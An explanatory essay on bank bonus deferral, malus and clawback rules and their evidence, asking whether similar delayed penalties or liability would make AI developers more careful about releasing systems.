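# Clawback-style liability for AI developers whose systems cause harm later

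## How pay can be withheld or taken back after harm appears

A clawback is a demand that someone return pay they have already received. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank regulators adopted clawbacks along with the milder measures of paying part of a bonus years late and cancelling that part before the employee gets it. All three make pay depend on what happens after the decision that earned it. In 2026, lawyers, journalists and the United States government have been asking whether the prospect of paying later would make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) more careful about what they release now.

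A banker who sells a product or builds up a position earns a bonus on it within the year, but the harm may surface much later, when the bank has paid the money and the banker may work somewhere else. *Bonus regulation* (Angeli and Gitay, 2015) gives two British examples. Banks mis-sold payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss, and the mis-selling took many years to come to light. Bank staff also manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, before the financial crisis, and regulators did not conclude their first investigations and impose fines until several years afterwards.

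Executives can take a great deal of money out of a firm before harm appears. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined securities filings for the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Both sums were well above what the teams' holdings had been worth in 2000, and neither bank clawed back any bonus. These payouts contradict the usual account that the executives lost their fortunes along with their firms, although their losses on paper were huge. Shares belonging to Lehman's chief executive, for example, fell from about $930 million at their 2007 peak to nothing.

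The filings establish that the executives could gain from good short-term results and keep the gains when those results reversed, but not that the bonuses caused the collapse. The executives held a lot of shares until the end, which suggests that they did not see it coming, and Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to recognise the risks may explain the executives' decisions.

### One bonus from award to final payment

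Angeli and Gitay give an example of a bonus under the British rules of the time. A bank awards an employee £500,000 at the end of the year, half in cash and half in the bank's shares. It pays out £200,000 immediately and the remaining £300,000 in three equal parts over the next three years. Holding back part of a bonus like this is called deferral. If nothing goes wrong, the employee has the full £500,000 by the end of the third year.

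Suppose that in the second year, before that year's payment, the bank discovers misconduct or a failure of risk management, or its own performance drops sharply. It can reduce or cancel what it has not yet paid, which is called malus. If it cancels the full amount, the employee loses £200,000. Malus cannot recover the £300,000 that the employee has already received.

If the misconduct comes to light only in the fifth year, the bank has nothing left to cancel through malus, but clawback lets it seek repayment of bonuses already paid. Since 2015 British regulators have required banks to be able to demand the return of the whole bonus, including the part paid immediately, for seven years after the award, and for up to ten for senior managers under investigation. The minimum grounds for clawback are narrower than for malus. They don't include a bad year for the bank, because the regulators thought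 clawback most appropriate where the employee bears some responsibility for what happened.

| What happens | Paid at award | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Employee keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problem appears | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Full malus in Year 2 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £0 | £0 | £300,000 |
| Full clawback in Year 5 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0, after returning £500,000 |

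In practice, a bank that applies malus keeps money it has not yet paid out, while a bank that applies clawback has to recover money from someone who may have spent it. The event that permits either step is called the trigger, and its definition determines when a bank can act.

People often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably, as the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, complains in its guidance on pay. Older documents add to the confusion by using "clawback" to mean cancelling unpaid money. In October 2025, the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) announced a cut in the longest wait for senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four. American clawback law has its own triggers.

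These rules cover a bank's material risk-takers, the employees whose decisions can materially affect the bank's risk. The group includes chief executives and traders, as well as people who approve new products. That last role is probably the closest in a bank to signing off the release of an AI system.

### Tail risk and moral hazard

Annual bonuses especially reward tail risks, which pay generously most of the time and very rarely produce a severe loss. Investors judge a fund manager against other managers, so the manager gains by taking risks that investors cannot see. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) argues that tail risks are the easiest to conceal.

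Suppose that each year a trading position has a 95 percent chance of earning a bank £10 million and a 5 percent chance of losing it £400 million. On average, the bank loses £10.5 million a year. A trader who receives 5 percent of the profit in good years and nothing in bad ones averages £475,000 a year. The trader also has about a 77 percent chance of going five years without a loss, and anyone who looked only at those years would think the trader was very good at the job.

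The trader in the example has a reason to take the position because somebody else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear the loss. Sakalauskaite and Harris, two economists at the Bank of England, say bankers' pay before the crisis worked in much the same way, giving them a large share in the gains and a smaller, limited exposure to the losses.

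Two conflicts of interest call for different remedies. Executives may take risks that their shareholders would refuse, and paying the executives in shares helps with that. Angeli and Gitay point to a second conflict, between shareholders and everyone else. Some shareholders want to take large risks, and tying an employee's pay more closely to those shareholders' interests could lead the bank to take more risk than a regulator thinks prudent. The second conflict will matter a good deal for AI.

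### The 2009 principles

International action on bank pay began with the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and became the Financial Stability Board that same year. It argued that high short-term profits had led to generous bonuses with too little regard for the longer-term risks employees were imposing on their firms. In surveys it cited, more than 80 percent of market participants thought pay had contributed to the build-up of those risks, though few thought it was the only cause.

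Under the principles, a bank should pay two employees differently if they earn the same profit this year at different risk. One might be a trader who closes every position by evening, and the other might arrange long-term loans that bring in large fees at the start and can go bad for years afterwards. Most banks had been paying the two alike. The Forum wanted banks to account for the risk when setting bonuses and to delay payment until the risk had passed. A bank could place some or all of a bonus in "the equivalent of an escrow account" and reverse it if the employee's positions, or the bank as a whole, did badly.

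The Forum expected voluntary reform by banks to fail, because a bank that tightened its pay rules on its own would be at a disadvantage in hiring. It also did not think that paying employees in shares was enough. Most employees below senior management saw the share price as almost independent of their own work, so they discounted the shares heavily and pushed for more cash.

The Forum acknowledged that its remedy has limits. Because bad outcomes from some risks are rare and large, a scheme that responds only to outcomes would still encourage tail risk, especially among employees who expect to leave soon. The Forum added that if a bank cannot judge an employee's performance in a line of business, it probably cannot judge the risks of that business either, and may want to do less of it.

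The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (September 2009) recommended that banks defer roughly 40 to 60 percent of variable pay for senior executives and other material risk-takers, and a larger share for the most senior executives, for at least three years. Banks should also have employees promise not to insure or hedge against losing the deferred pay, since doing so would shield them from the loss.

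### The question for AI developers

A company that releases an AI system gains revenue and market share immediately but learns about some of the faults later. Liability would attach a later cost to the release. By October 2026, the Trump administration had embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), but that policy leaves open who would pay. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for making AI companies pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, but warns that such a rule might not work and could curtail open-source development. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changing the law before relying on it.

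The target of such a penalty needs to be defined carefully because "overconfident system" can mean two things. It can refer to a developer's decision to release a system with more trust in its safety or accuracy than the evidence supports (overconfident release), or to output that expresses more certainty than the system's accuracy justifies.

Researchers can measure the second kind by comparing stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's stated chance of resolving a conjecture averaged 61.7 percent, but the actual rate was 10.3 percent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a smaller gap for GPT-5.6 Sol in a question-answering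 test. Where the model's stated confidence was highest, it averaged about 98 percent, and about 82 percent of those answers were right. On the plain version of the same test, the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its stated confidence.

On a third task, the gap nearly disappears. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, although most models from a month earlier were overconfident, some by more than 20 points. The three tests used different settings, so the comparison is rough. But calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a single figure for a model would be misleading. A high accuracy score can't substitute for a calibration measurement either, since the most accurate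 of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

A developer's own overconfidence is harder to measure, but at least one method is promising. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test that takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the results. The developer can then predict a rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter. An actual rate much higher than the prediction would be evidence that the developer was overconfident in releasing the model. The method has most trouble with models that use outside tools, because the test has to recreate whatever those tools would have acted on.

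A model can overstate its certainty without its developer being overconfident in releasing it, and the reverse can also happen. A developer might know that its model overstates its certainty, and so warn customers and restrict its use. Another might release a well-calibrated model after badly underestimating how people would misuse it. A later penalty can only influence the developer's judgement, so overconfident release is the natural target. The model's miscalibration matters mainly where the developer knew of it or should have checked.

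A penalty can reduce the pay of the person who approved the release, as malus and clawback do in a bank, or it can come out of the company's assets, as damages do. *No one is personally accountable for AI* (Tsetis, 2026) argues that executives who knowingly put the public at risk should personally face legal consequences. If only the company is penalized, an executive may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays.

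Penalties on companies are also limited. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a firm's liability effectively stops at what it can pay, and victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay in full judgment-proof. Penalties on individuals cannot make up the shortfall. Losing £500,000 would hurt almost anyone, but that sum would compensate very few victims of a large accident. Withholding employees' pay would also not restrain a company whose owners want to take the risk, if pay is withheld only when those owners suffer a loss.

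The analogy between bank pay rules and AI developer liability may fail in several ways, one of which is who suffers the harm. A bad loan hurts the bank that made it before it hurts anyone else, so the bank's owners have some reason of their own to want the bonus back. Harm from an AI system may fall mostly on users or strangers, and the developer then bears the loss only if the law makes it liable.

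Measurement is another difficulty. Loan losses eventually appear in a bank's accounts as a sum of money, even though the Forum found that many tail risks could not be measured beforehand. With AI, it can be unclear even after the harm who was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, the businesses that deploy the systems, and users. A trigger for malus or damages would have to account for both problems.

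Deferral periods are also harder to set for AI developers because there is no comparable record of how long harm takes to appear. British officials could compare their deferral periods with an average business cycle of five and a half years and credit cycles of eight to thirty years. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that some AI harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of skills, build up over months of use and that fixed tests before release cannot detect them. That argument is more about the tests than the length of the delay, so it gives little guidance on whether a developer's money should stay at risk for one year or ten.

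## How delaying a bonus changes the decision to take risk

British regulators lengthened the wait for bankers' bonuses in 2016 and shortened it in October 2025. The wait is meant to make employees think harder about what could go wrong before they are paid. It probably does, but a delayed bonus is also worth less to the employee, and the shareholders who decide the rest of the pay package may want the employee to take the risk.

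### The British rules

Before the crisis, British banks could pay a whole bonus in cash at the end of the year. Angeli and Gitay explain that since 2010 banks have had to pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments, which lose value if the bank does badly. Banks must also defer part of the bonus. The 2016 version of the *Remuneration Structures* chapter of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook set the minimum deferral at 40 percent, or 60 percent for a bonus of at least £500,000.

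The 2016 change lengthened the wait but kept these percentages the same, the legal news service CMS Law-Now reported when the regulators announced it in 2015. Senior managers had to wait seven years for all their deferred money and received none of it in the first three. Risk managers had to wait five years. The regulators had proposed five years for other material risk-takers but settled on three. They had raised that to four by the end of 2021, according to a later version of the PRA Rulebook.

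In October 2025 the regulators replaced all of these periods with a single minimum of four years. Under the final rules in the PRA's policy statement *PS21/25* (2025), banks can also start releasing deferred money to senior managers after one year. Banks now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. Half of the bonus must still be in shares or similar instruments, but a bank can pay more of the immediate part in cash if it puts more shares into the deferred part.

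The clawback window did not change. The PRA's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), exempts material risk-takers from deferral if they earn no more than £660,000 in total and bonuses make up no more than 33 percent of that.

For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the fastest payment that each set of rules allows works out as follows.

| | 2016 rules | October 2025 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
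| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Release | £120,000 a year, years 3 to 7 | £117,000 a year, years 1 to 4 |
| Average wait for deferred money | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Still unpaid just after the year 3 payment | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Minimum clawback window | 7 years, extendable to 10 | 7 years, extendable to 10 |

The PRA chose four years partly because of its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface. In recent years, about 70 percent surfaced within four years of the decision, and fewer than half within three. Yet after three years, a bank that pays as fast as it can is holding only £117,000 of the £1 million.

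The PRA accepts that more problems could now surface after the bank has paid out, and it relies on other measures to deal with them. Banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and they can cut the employee's bonuses from other years or use clawback. But a freeze helps only if someone already suspects a problem, and an employee who left long ago may have no other bonuses to cut. The PRA chose four years partly to bring Britain closer to other countries' rules and help its banks recruit, so the figure is not an estimate of the ideal delay.

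### A safe strategy and a risky one

Suppose a banker can choose between two strategies. The safe one earns a bonus of 100. The risky one earns 130 but brings a 30 percent chance that the bank will collapse within five years, and a collapse cancels any deferred pay. If the bank pays the whole bonus immediately, the banker earns more from the risky strategy.

Now suppose the bank defers 60 percent of the bonus for five years. The banker discounts future pay at 10 percent a year, so 100 paid in five years is worth about 62 today.

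- The safe strategy is worth 40 now plus 60 × 0.62 for the deferred part, or about 77.3.
- The risky strategy is worth 52 now plus 78 × 0.7 × 0.62 for the deferred part, or about 85.9.

The banker still prefers the risky strategy, although its advantage has shrunk from 30 to less than 9. If the bank defers a share *d* of the bonus, the safe strategy is worth about 100 − 37.9*d* to the banker and the risky one about 130 − 73.5*d*. The two are equal when *d* is about 0.84, so the bank would have to defer more than about 84 percent of the bonus to change the banker's decision.

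Impatience accounts for part of that. A banker who valued later money as highly as money today would switch at about 77 percent. Discounting lowers the value to the banker of the deferred part, the only part a collapse can take away, so the money the bank pays immediately counts for more.

The length of the delay also affects the decision to take risk. The next table assumes that the yearly risk of collapse stays the same while the bank holds the money.

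| Wait for the deferred money | Share the bank must defer to make the safe strategy better |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | No share is enough |
| 4 years | 95% |
| 5 years | 84% |
| 10 years | 68% |
| 20 years | 75% |
| 30 years | 86% |

A three-year delay is too short because the bank has about an 81 percent chance of lasting that long, and 81 percent of 130 is still more than 100. A ten-year delay covers many more of the collapses. With much longer delays, the banker values the deferred money so little that the threat of losing it becomes a weaker deterrent.

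These figures assume that the banker receives all the deferred money at the end. If the bank paid it in five equal yearly parts instead, the risky strategy would still be worth more to the banker even with the whole bonus deferred, at about 81 against 76. British rules allow yearly parts, so they are weaker than the stated deferral period suggests.

If 60 percent of the bonus were deferred for five years and clawback also made the banker return the immediate 52 after a collapse, the banker would value the risky strategy at about 76.2, just below the safe one. But to prefer the safe strategy, the banker would have to believe that the bank had about a nine in ten chance of getting the money back.

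The banker in this example knows the odds, but a real banker may not. The example also assumes the bonuses stay at 100 and 130 whatever the rule, but shareholders have no reason to keep them fixed.

### How shareholders respond to a deferral rule

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose shareholders can redesign the manager's pay contract. The manager decides once how much care to take over the bank's risks. Care takes effort and nobody else can observe it, but it makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date. Through the contract, shareholders effectively choose the level of care. They want less than would be best for society, because the expectation that the government will bail out the bank's lenders lets the bank borrow too cheaply.

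Without any rule, the shareholders' cheapest contract pays the manager a single bonus on a single date, and only if the bank has survived until then. Survival to a later date is better evidence of care, because careful and careless managers often produce the same results for a year or two. But the manager is more impatient than the shareholders, so with each year of delay they must promise a larger bonus to give the manager the same value today.

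The condition for getting the manager to take a given amount of care is

*B* × *I* = *c*′

where *B* is what the bonus is worth to the manager today, *I* measures how much survival up to the payment date reveals about care, and *c*′ is the cost to the manager of taking slightly more care. Shareholders who want more care can therefore raise the value of the bonus or pay it later, when *I* is higher.

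A regulator now sets a minimum wait. If nothing else in the contract changed, the effect would be unclear, as in the table of waits, because the bonus would depend on better information but would be worth less. But shareholders can enlarge the bonus or replace part of it with fixed pay, so they can still obtain any level of care they like, though the rule changes how much each level costs them.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the extra cost like a tax. Suppose shareholders would pay the bonus after one year if they wanted little care and after three years if they wanted a lot. A three-year minimum makes the first contract more expensive and doesn't change the second, so shareholders have a reason to ask for more care. If the contract that produced more care paid out earlier, the same rule would give them a reason to ask for less.

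Which of these happens depends partly on what the manager could earn elsewhere. If other employers are making good offers, those offers fix the total value of the package. The shareholders then have no reason to raise *B*, and can get the manager to take more care only by making the bonus depend on longer survival. More care therefore goes with later payment, and a moderate deferral rule reliably increases care.

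A manager without good offers is already paid more than it would take to keep them. Shareholders can then get more care through a bigger bonus, a later one or both. A rule requiring a slightly longer wait can increase care, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how quickly survival reveals what the manager did. If the risk of failure is the same every year, for example, the cheapest time to pay the bonus, in years, is one divided by the gap between the two discount rates. A gap of 25 percentage points gives four years, however much care the shareholders want. A minimum wait slightly above four years would then raise the cost of every level of care in much the same way, so shareholders would choose the same level as before.

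Very long deferral backfires in every version of the model. More care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. As the minimum wait grows, this cost comes to outweigh everything else, so shareholders ask for less care and, in the limit, none. The table showed a different problem, in which bonuses stayed fixed and the banker stopped caring about distant money.

Hoffmann and colleagues use "clawback" to mean malus, the cancellation of pay that has not yet been paid out, because an impatient manager will already have spent whatever the bank has paid. In their model, requiring malus for bonuses adds nothing, because shareholders already make the bonus conditional on the bank's survival. If the deferral rule is strict and the manager has good offers elsewhere, shareholders make up the lost value with fixed pay, which malus on bonuses does not cover. Extending malus to base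 pay prevents this and guarantees a minimum level of care from the manager, because shareholders have no other part of the contract left to adjust. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Martin Wheatley, of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, had considered such an extension.

The model gives some reason to doubt the single four-year minimum that Britain adopted in 2025. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that one rule for traders, managers and chief executives will backfire for at least some of them. A trader can often leave for a hedge fund that the rules don't cover. An executive's best alternative is more likely to be a job at another bank under the same rules, so stricter deferral makes that job less attractive too. The PRA preferred one period because it is simpler, though a bank can still choose a longer one for particular employees.

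The old British rules may have been too strict by the model's test, but the evidence is weak. In the model, a rise in fixed pay after a deferral rule is introduced is a sign that the rule has gone too far. The Bank of England saw banks shift pay towards salaries, and it hopes that shorter deferral will help to reverse this. But Angeli and Gitay blamed the shift particularly on the European Union's cap on bonuses, which Britain removed in 2023.

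Even a well-chosen pay rule leaves shareholders wanting too much risk. Capital requirements reduce that desire directly by making them put more of their own money into the bank, and Hoffmann and colleagues find that there is less for pay rules to correct where capital requirements are high. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that did not have to pay for the harm its systems caused.

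### Penalties for bad luck, and steeper bonuses

What triggers the loss of a bonus matters as much as how long the bonus is delayed. *Bankers' pay and excessive risk*, a Bank of England staff paper (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2015), also studies a bank that creditors expect the government to rescue. If the bank pays its executives in deferred shares, they want to take the same risks as the shareholders. Paying them in the bank's debt does no better, because the expected rescue makes the debt look safer than it is.

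Malus and clawback can correct executives' choices if the penalty depends on the risk they took. If the bank can only penalize failure, the penalty is still better than none, but it makes executives too cautious about some projects and leaves them too bold about others.

Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2015) explain in *Fixing bankers' pay* that the size of the expected penalty affects which projects bankers choose. Bankers who expect to lose a lot after any bad result may choose safe assets over riskier projects with better returns. If the expected loss is small, they may keep choosing risky projects with poor returns, which are attractive only because taxpayers would bear some of the losses.

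In the staff paper's illustrative calculation, executives' choices came closest to the best ones for society when they expected to lose about 20 percent of their bonus if the bank failed, even though a 60 percent loss failed to deter the banker in the earlier example. The goal in that example was to make the banker choose the safe strategy. Thanassoulis and Tanaka instead want executives to take a risk when its return covers the full cost, including the cost to taxpayers, and a penalty strong enough to stop every risky project would stop some good ones.

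Tanaka and Thanassoulis's remedy is to penalise poor risk management and spare people whose sound decisions turned out badly. To do that, a bank needs to know years later who made a decision and which models and analyses they used. It also needs to have told its staff beforehand what standard it would judge them by. Tanaka and Thanassoulis think a bank that cannot do this should use clawback more sparingly.

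British clawback is closer to this design than British malus, because a bad year for the bank is not enough to trigger clawback. The PRA Rulebook requires evidence of misbehaviour or serious error, or a serious failure of risk management. For a risk-management failure, the bank must also consider how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility they had.

Even with a well-chosen trigger, shareholders can still change how steeply the bonus rises with results. In *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, a revised version of the staff paper, Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2016) find that such a change can completely cancel the effect of clawback.

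Shareholders who want the bank to take risk can offset clawback by changing the bonuses. In the earlier example, if we ignore discounting and assume the bank can always recover the whole bonus after a collapse, the risky strategy's bonus of 130 is worth 91 on average. The safe strategy pays 100, so clawback makes it the better choice for the banker. But the shareholders can instead offer 50 for the safe result and 140 for the risky one. The risky strategy is then worth 98 to the banker after clawback, almost twice as much as the safe one. The shareholders pay no more on average than the 100 they would have paid for safety, and the bank has fully complied with the clawback rule.

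A badly designed scheme can leave bankers with a strong incentive to take excessive risks, but neither version of the paper finds that clawback by itself makes them take more risk than they would without it. The worst outcomes are that shareholders undo the clawback's effect, or that the bank punishes bad luck so heavily that its staff turn down risks worth taking.

Thanassoulis and Tanaka conclude that clawback must be paired with a limit on how sharply pay can rise with the bank's market value. The limit would have to cover share options, which pay nothing below a set share price and pay more the further the price rises above it. Linking pay to the bank's borrowing rate could achieve the same result as clawback without requiring anyone to return money, but it would need the same limit.

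Economists disagree about whether simply capping bonuses would work instead. Hakenes and Schnabel, in earlier work that the staff paper discusses, found that a cap could correct the incentive. Thanassoulis and Tanaka reply that this model allowed only one positive level of bonus, so a cap had the same effect as a flatter or less curved pay scale. When results can vary across a full range, a bank can keep its bonuses under the cap and pay the maximum only for very high returns. Hoffmann and colleagues also oppose caps, because getting a manager to take more care generally requires a larger bonus.

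The limit on steepness seems the better targeted of these ideas, since it deals with the method shareholders would use to get around clawback. It would still be hard to enforce, because regulators who looked only at the bonus contract would miss other ways a bank can encourage risk. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) point out that a bank can do so by promoting people who bring in extraordinary earnings and dismissing executives who miss a demanding target for returns.

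## What happened when banks had to defer bonuses

The rules changed how banks pay their staff, and researchers have measured those changes fairly well. It is much less certain whether the rules also made banks safer. Studies of risk at real banks either can't separate deferral from other reforms or test a different rule. The only experiments that varied malus on its own used students playing for small sums.

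British regulators have changed their pay rules several times, and researchers can compare what happened before and after each change. The 2010 Remuneration Code made banks defer part of their risk-takers' bonuses. A cap on bonuses followed in 2014, and longer deferral for senior staff in 2016. The regulators removed the cap in 2023. Most of the research uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. The method is reliable only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

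### Longer deferral and higher pay

The 2016 change is the most useful one for studying deferral because it raised the minimum wait for certain senior staff in each bank from three years to five or seven, while their colleagues stayed at three. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, used pay records that six major British banks had sent to their regulator between 2014 and 2019. To study deferral, they followed 778 material risk-takers at five of those banks from 2014 to 2017.

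| | Longer deferral (298 people) | No change (480 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in total pay, 2015 to 2016 | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Growth in fixed pay, 2015 to 2016 | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Share of bonus deferred, 2015 | 55% | 53% |
| Share of bonus deferred, 2016 | 53% | 52% |
| Share deferred beyond the legal minimum, 2015 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Share deferred beyond the legal minimum, 2016 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
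| Share deferred beyond the legal minimum, 2017 | 3.3% | 2.6% |

Total pay grew by 2.1 percentage points more for the people who had to wait longer for their bonuses. Their fixed pay also grew faster, so bigger bonuses for a good year don't explain the difference. The banks seem to have compensated them for the delay, as the theory of deferral predicts.

Some of that compensation would be for the wait and some for the greater chance of losing the money. Sakalauskaite and Harris calculate that, at a discount rate of 4 percent, the wait accounts for somewhat less than the rise they estimated. But if employees were as impatient as the banker in the earlier example, whose rate was 10 percent, the wait alone could probably account for the whole rise.

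The banks also cut back on voluntary deferral. In 2015 they deferred slightly more of each bonus than the law required, and in 2016 this extra amount roughly halved for the affected staff. The total share deferred fell only from 55 to 53 percent, so the longer wait applied to a slightly smaller part of the bonus. By 2017 the extra deferral had partly recovered and was higher for the affected staff than for their colleagues.

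The main weakness is that the affected staff were more senior, and senior people's pay may rise faster anyway. Sakalauskaite and Harris could not account for changes in position or seniority, so they could not rule out promotions as the cause. Britain also introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016, which made the most senior executives personally accountable for their parts of the bank, and banks may have paid them more for accepting that responsibility. The regime covered the people with seven-year deferral but not those with five-year deferral.

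The results for these two groups differ somewhat between tests. In the main test, pay rose significantly more for the five-year group than for unaffected colleagues. The new regime covered only the seven-year group, so this suggests that it was not the whole explanation. Another test compared the affected staff's pay growth in 2016 with 2015 and 2017. The extra growth in 2016 was statistically significant for the seven-year group but not for the five-year group. However, the full four-year panel included only 31 people from the seven-year group, and the new regime could also have affected their pay.

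A comparison among people who all had five-year deferral in 2016 is more favourable to the theory. Pay grew faster for those who had moved up from three years than for those already at five. Longer deferral probably did raise pay, but it is hard to say by how much. The study did not measure whether anyone took less risk under longer deferral.

### The bonus cap and the move to fixed pay

The European Union set the 2014 cap while Britain was still a member. It limited a risk-taker's bonus to 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent if shareholders agreed. Because the cap limited a ratio, a bank could keep total pay the same by raising the fixed part.

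Suppose a bank wants to pay a trader £1.4 million in total, and the trader's salary is £400,000. Under a 200 percent cap, the largest bonus on that salary is £800,000. But if the bank raises the salary to about £467,000, it can pay a bonus of about £933,000 to reach the £1.4 million. Deferral, malus and clawback don't apply to the extra £67,000 of salary.

The British records contain signs of this adjustment. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared people whose bonuses had reached 175 to 200 percent of fixed pay with colleagues whose bonuses were between 100 and 175 percent. The following year, fixed pay grew by about 5 percent more in the higher-bonus group, while total pay grew at about the same rate in both groups. Most of the increase in fixed pay came through role-based allowances, which are fixed payments attached to a particular job.

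Only about 4 percent of staff were that close to the limit, but the records begin in the year the cap took effect, so they don't show the initial adjustment. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from banks' annual disclosures going back to 2011. That year, bonuses at British banks averaged about 260 percent of fixed pay for less senior risk-takers and about 200 percent for senior ones. Both averages fell below 100 percent after the cap took effect. Part of the fall may come from a change in who counted as a risk-taker, because the number of people counted roughly tripled between 2013 and 2014.

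The bonus cap and the deferral rules partly worked against each other. A smaller bonus gives an employee less reason to take risks, but it also leaves the bank with less to withhold. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023), in *Does the bonus cap work?*, reviewed the research and found no study that had clearly identified how the cap affected the risks individual bankers took. They attribute this to a lack of suitable data.

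### Chief executives' pay across countries

Besides deferral, the Financial Stability Board asked banks in 2009 to pay smaller bonuses where risks were higher. Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues (2020), in *How post-crisis regulation has affected bank CEO compensation*, found that chief executives' pay moved in that direction after the reforms, with those at riskier banks receiving less variable pay than those at safer banks, especially in investment banking.

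Chief executives' pay changed, but the study found no significant difference between banks in countries that had directly adopted the Board's principles and banks elsewhere. It therefore cannot attribute the change to national rules.

The team had reached a different conclusion in an earlier draft, *How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation* (2018), which reported that chief executives' pay had changed more at banks in countries applying the principles than at other banks. The draft covered 173 banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014, and about three quarters of the banks were in adopting countries. For each bank, the team calculated how much of the chief executive's pay was variable and how closely that share followed the bank's profits and share-price volatility. The published version dropped the claim that pay had changed more in adopting countries, but Sakalauskaite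 and Harris still attributed it to the study in 2022.

The finding of no difference has at least two possible explanations. Boards everywhere may have become more cautious after the crisis, whatever their regulators did. Or banks outside the adopting countries may have copied the principles, perhaps because their investors expected it. The comparison would then miss a real effect. The variable share of chief executives' pay fell from 54 to 47 percent after 2011, but profits were also changing, and bonuses would have fallen somewhat in weak years under any rules.

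### Malus in the laboratory

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers can change the bonus scheme and nothing else. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019), participants chose one of several assets, some much riskier than others. They first invested an imaginary inheritance and were not paid for the result. Then they chose again as investment managers at an imaginary bank, this time for a cash bonus.

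The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three schemes:

- Under the proportional scheme, participants earned a share of any positive return and lost nothing if the return was negative.
- The capped scheme was the same, except that the bonus had a maximum.
- Under the malus scheme, participants earned the proportional bonus but lost it if the asset made a loss in the next period.

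The participants were 392 master's students at the London School of Economics, according to a consultancy's summary, *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* (Guerdon Associates, 2019). Those on the proportional scheme took more risk with the bank's money than they had with the inheritance. Participants with a cap or malus were less likely to choose high-risk assets than those on the proportional scheme. This is probably the most direct evidence that the threat of losing a bonus changes behavior.

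The researchers then paid the bonus only if the return reached a high target. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

Malus did better than the cap in a separate test of effort, in which participants could do tedious sums to reveal more assets to choose from. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues) reports that about 19 percent of participants attempted no sums with a cap, compared with 9 percent with the proportional bonus and 7 percent with malus. A cap limits the gain from finding a better investment, while malus preserves it as long as the investment holds up.

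Harris, Tanaka and Soane later ran an experiment on competition for bonuses with 253 participants. They were also university students, according to the City A.M. article *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking*. Malus and the cap again reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a participant's own result. But people took more risk when it depended on doing better than other participants, and malus and the cap then had much less effect.

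A simple example suggests why. Suppose a safe asset earns a bonus of 100. A risky asset earns a bonus of 160, but malus cancels it half the time, so it is worth 80 on average and the safe asset is the better choice. Now suppose only people who beat their rivals get a bonus, and those who choose the safe asset do so one time in five. The safe asset is then worth 20 on average. Under the same malus rule, the risky asset is worth more if those who choose it beat their rivals more than one time in four. The threat of losing the bonus later has little effect because people who play safe will usually get no bonus anyway.

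This is a problem for any scheme in an industry where companies race each other, as AI developers do to release new models. A developer could defer its staff's bonuses for years and still encourage a hasty release by paying them only to the team that releases first. However, participants in the experiment took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

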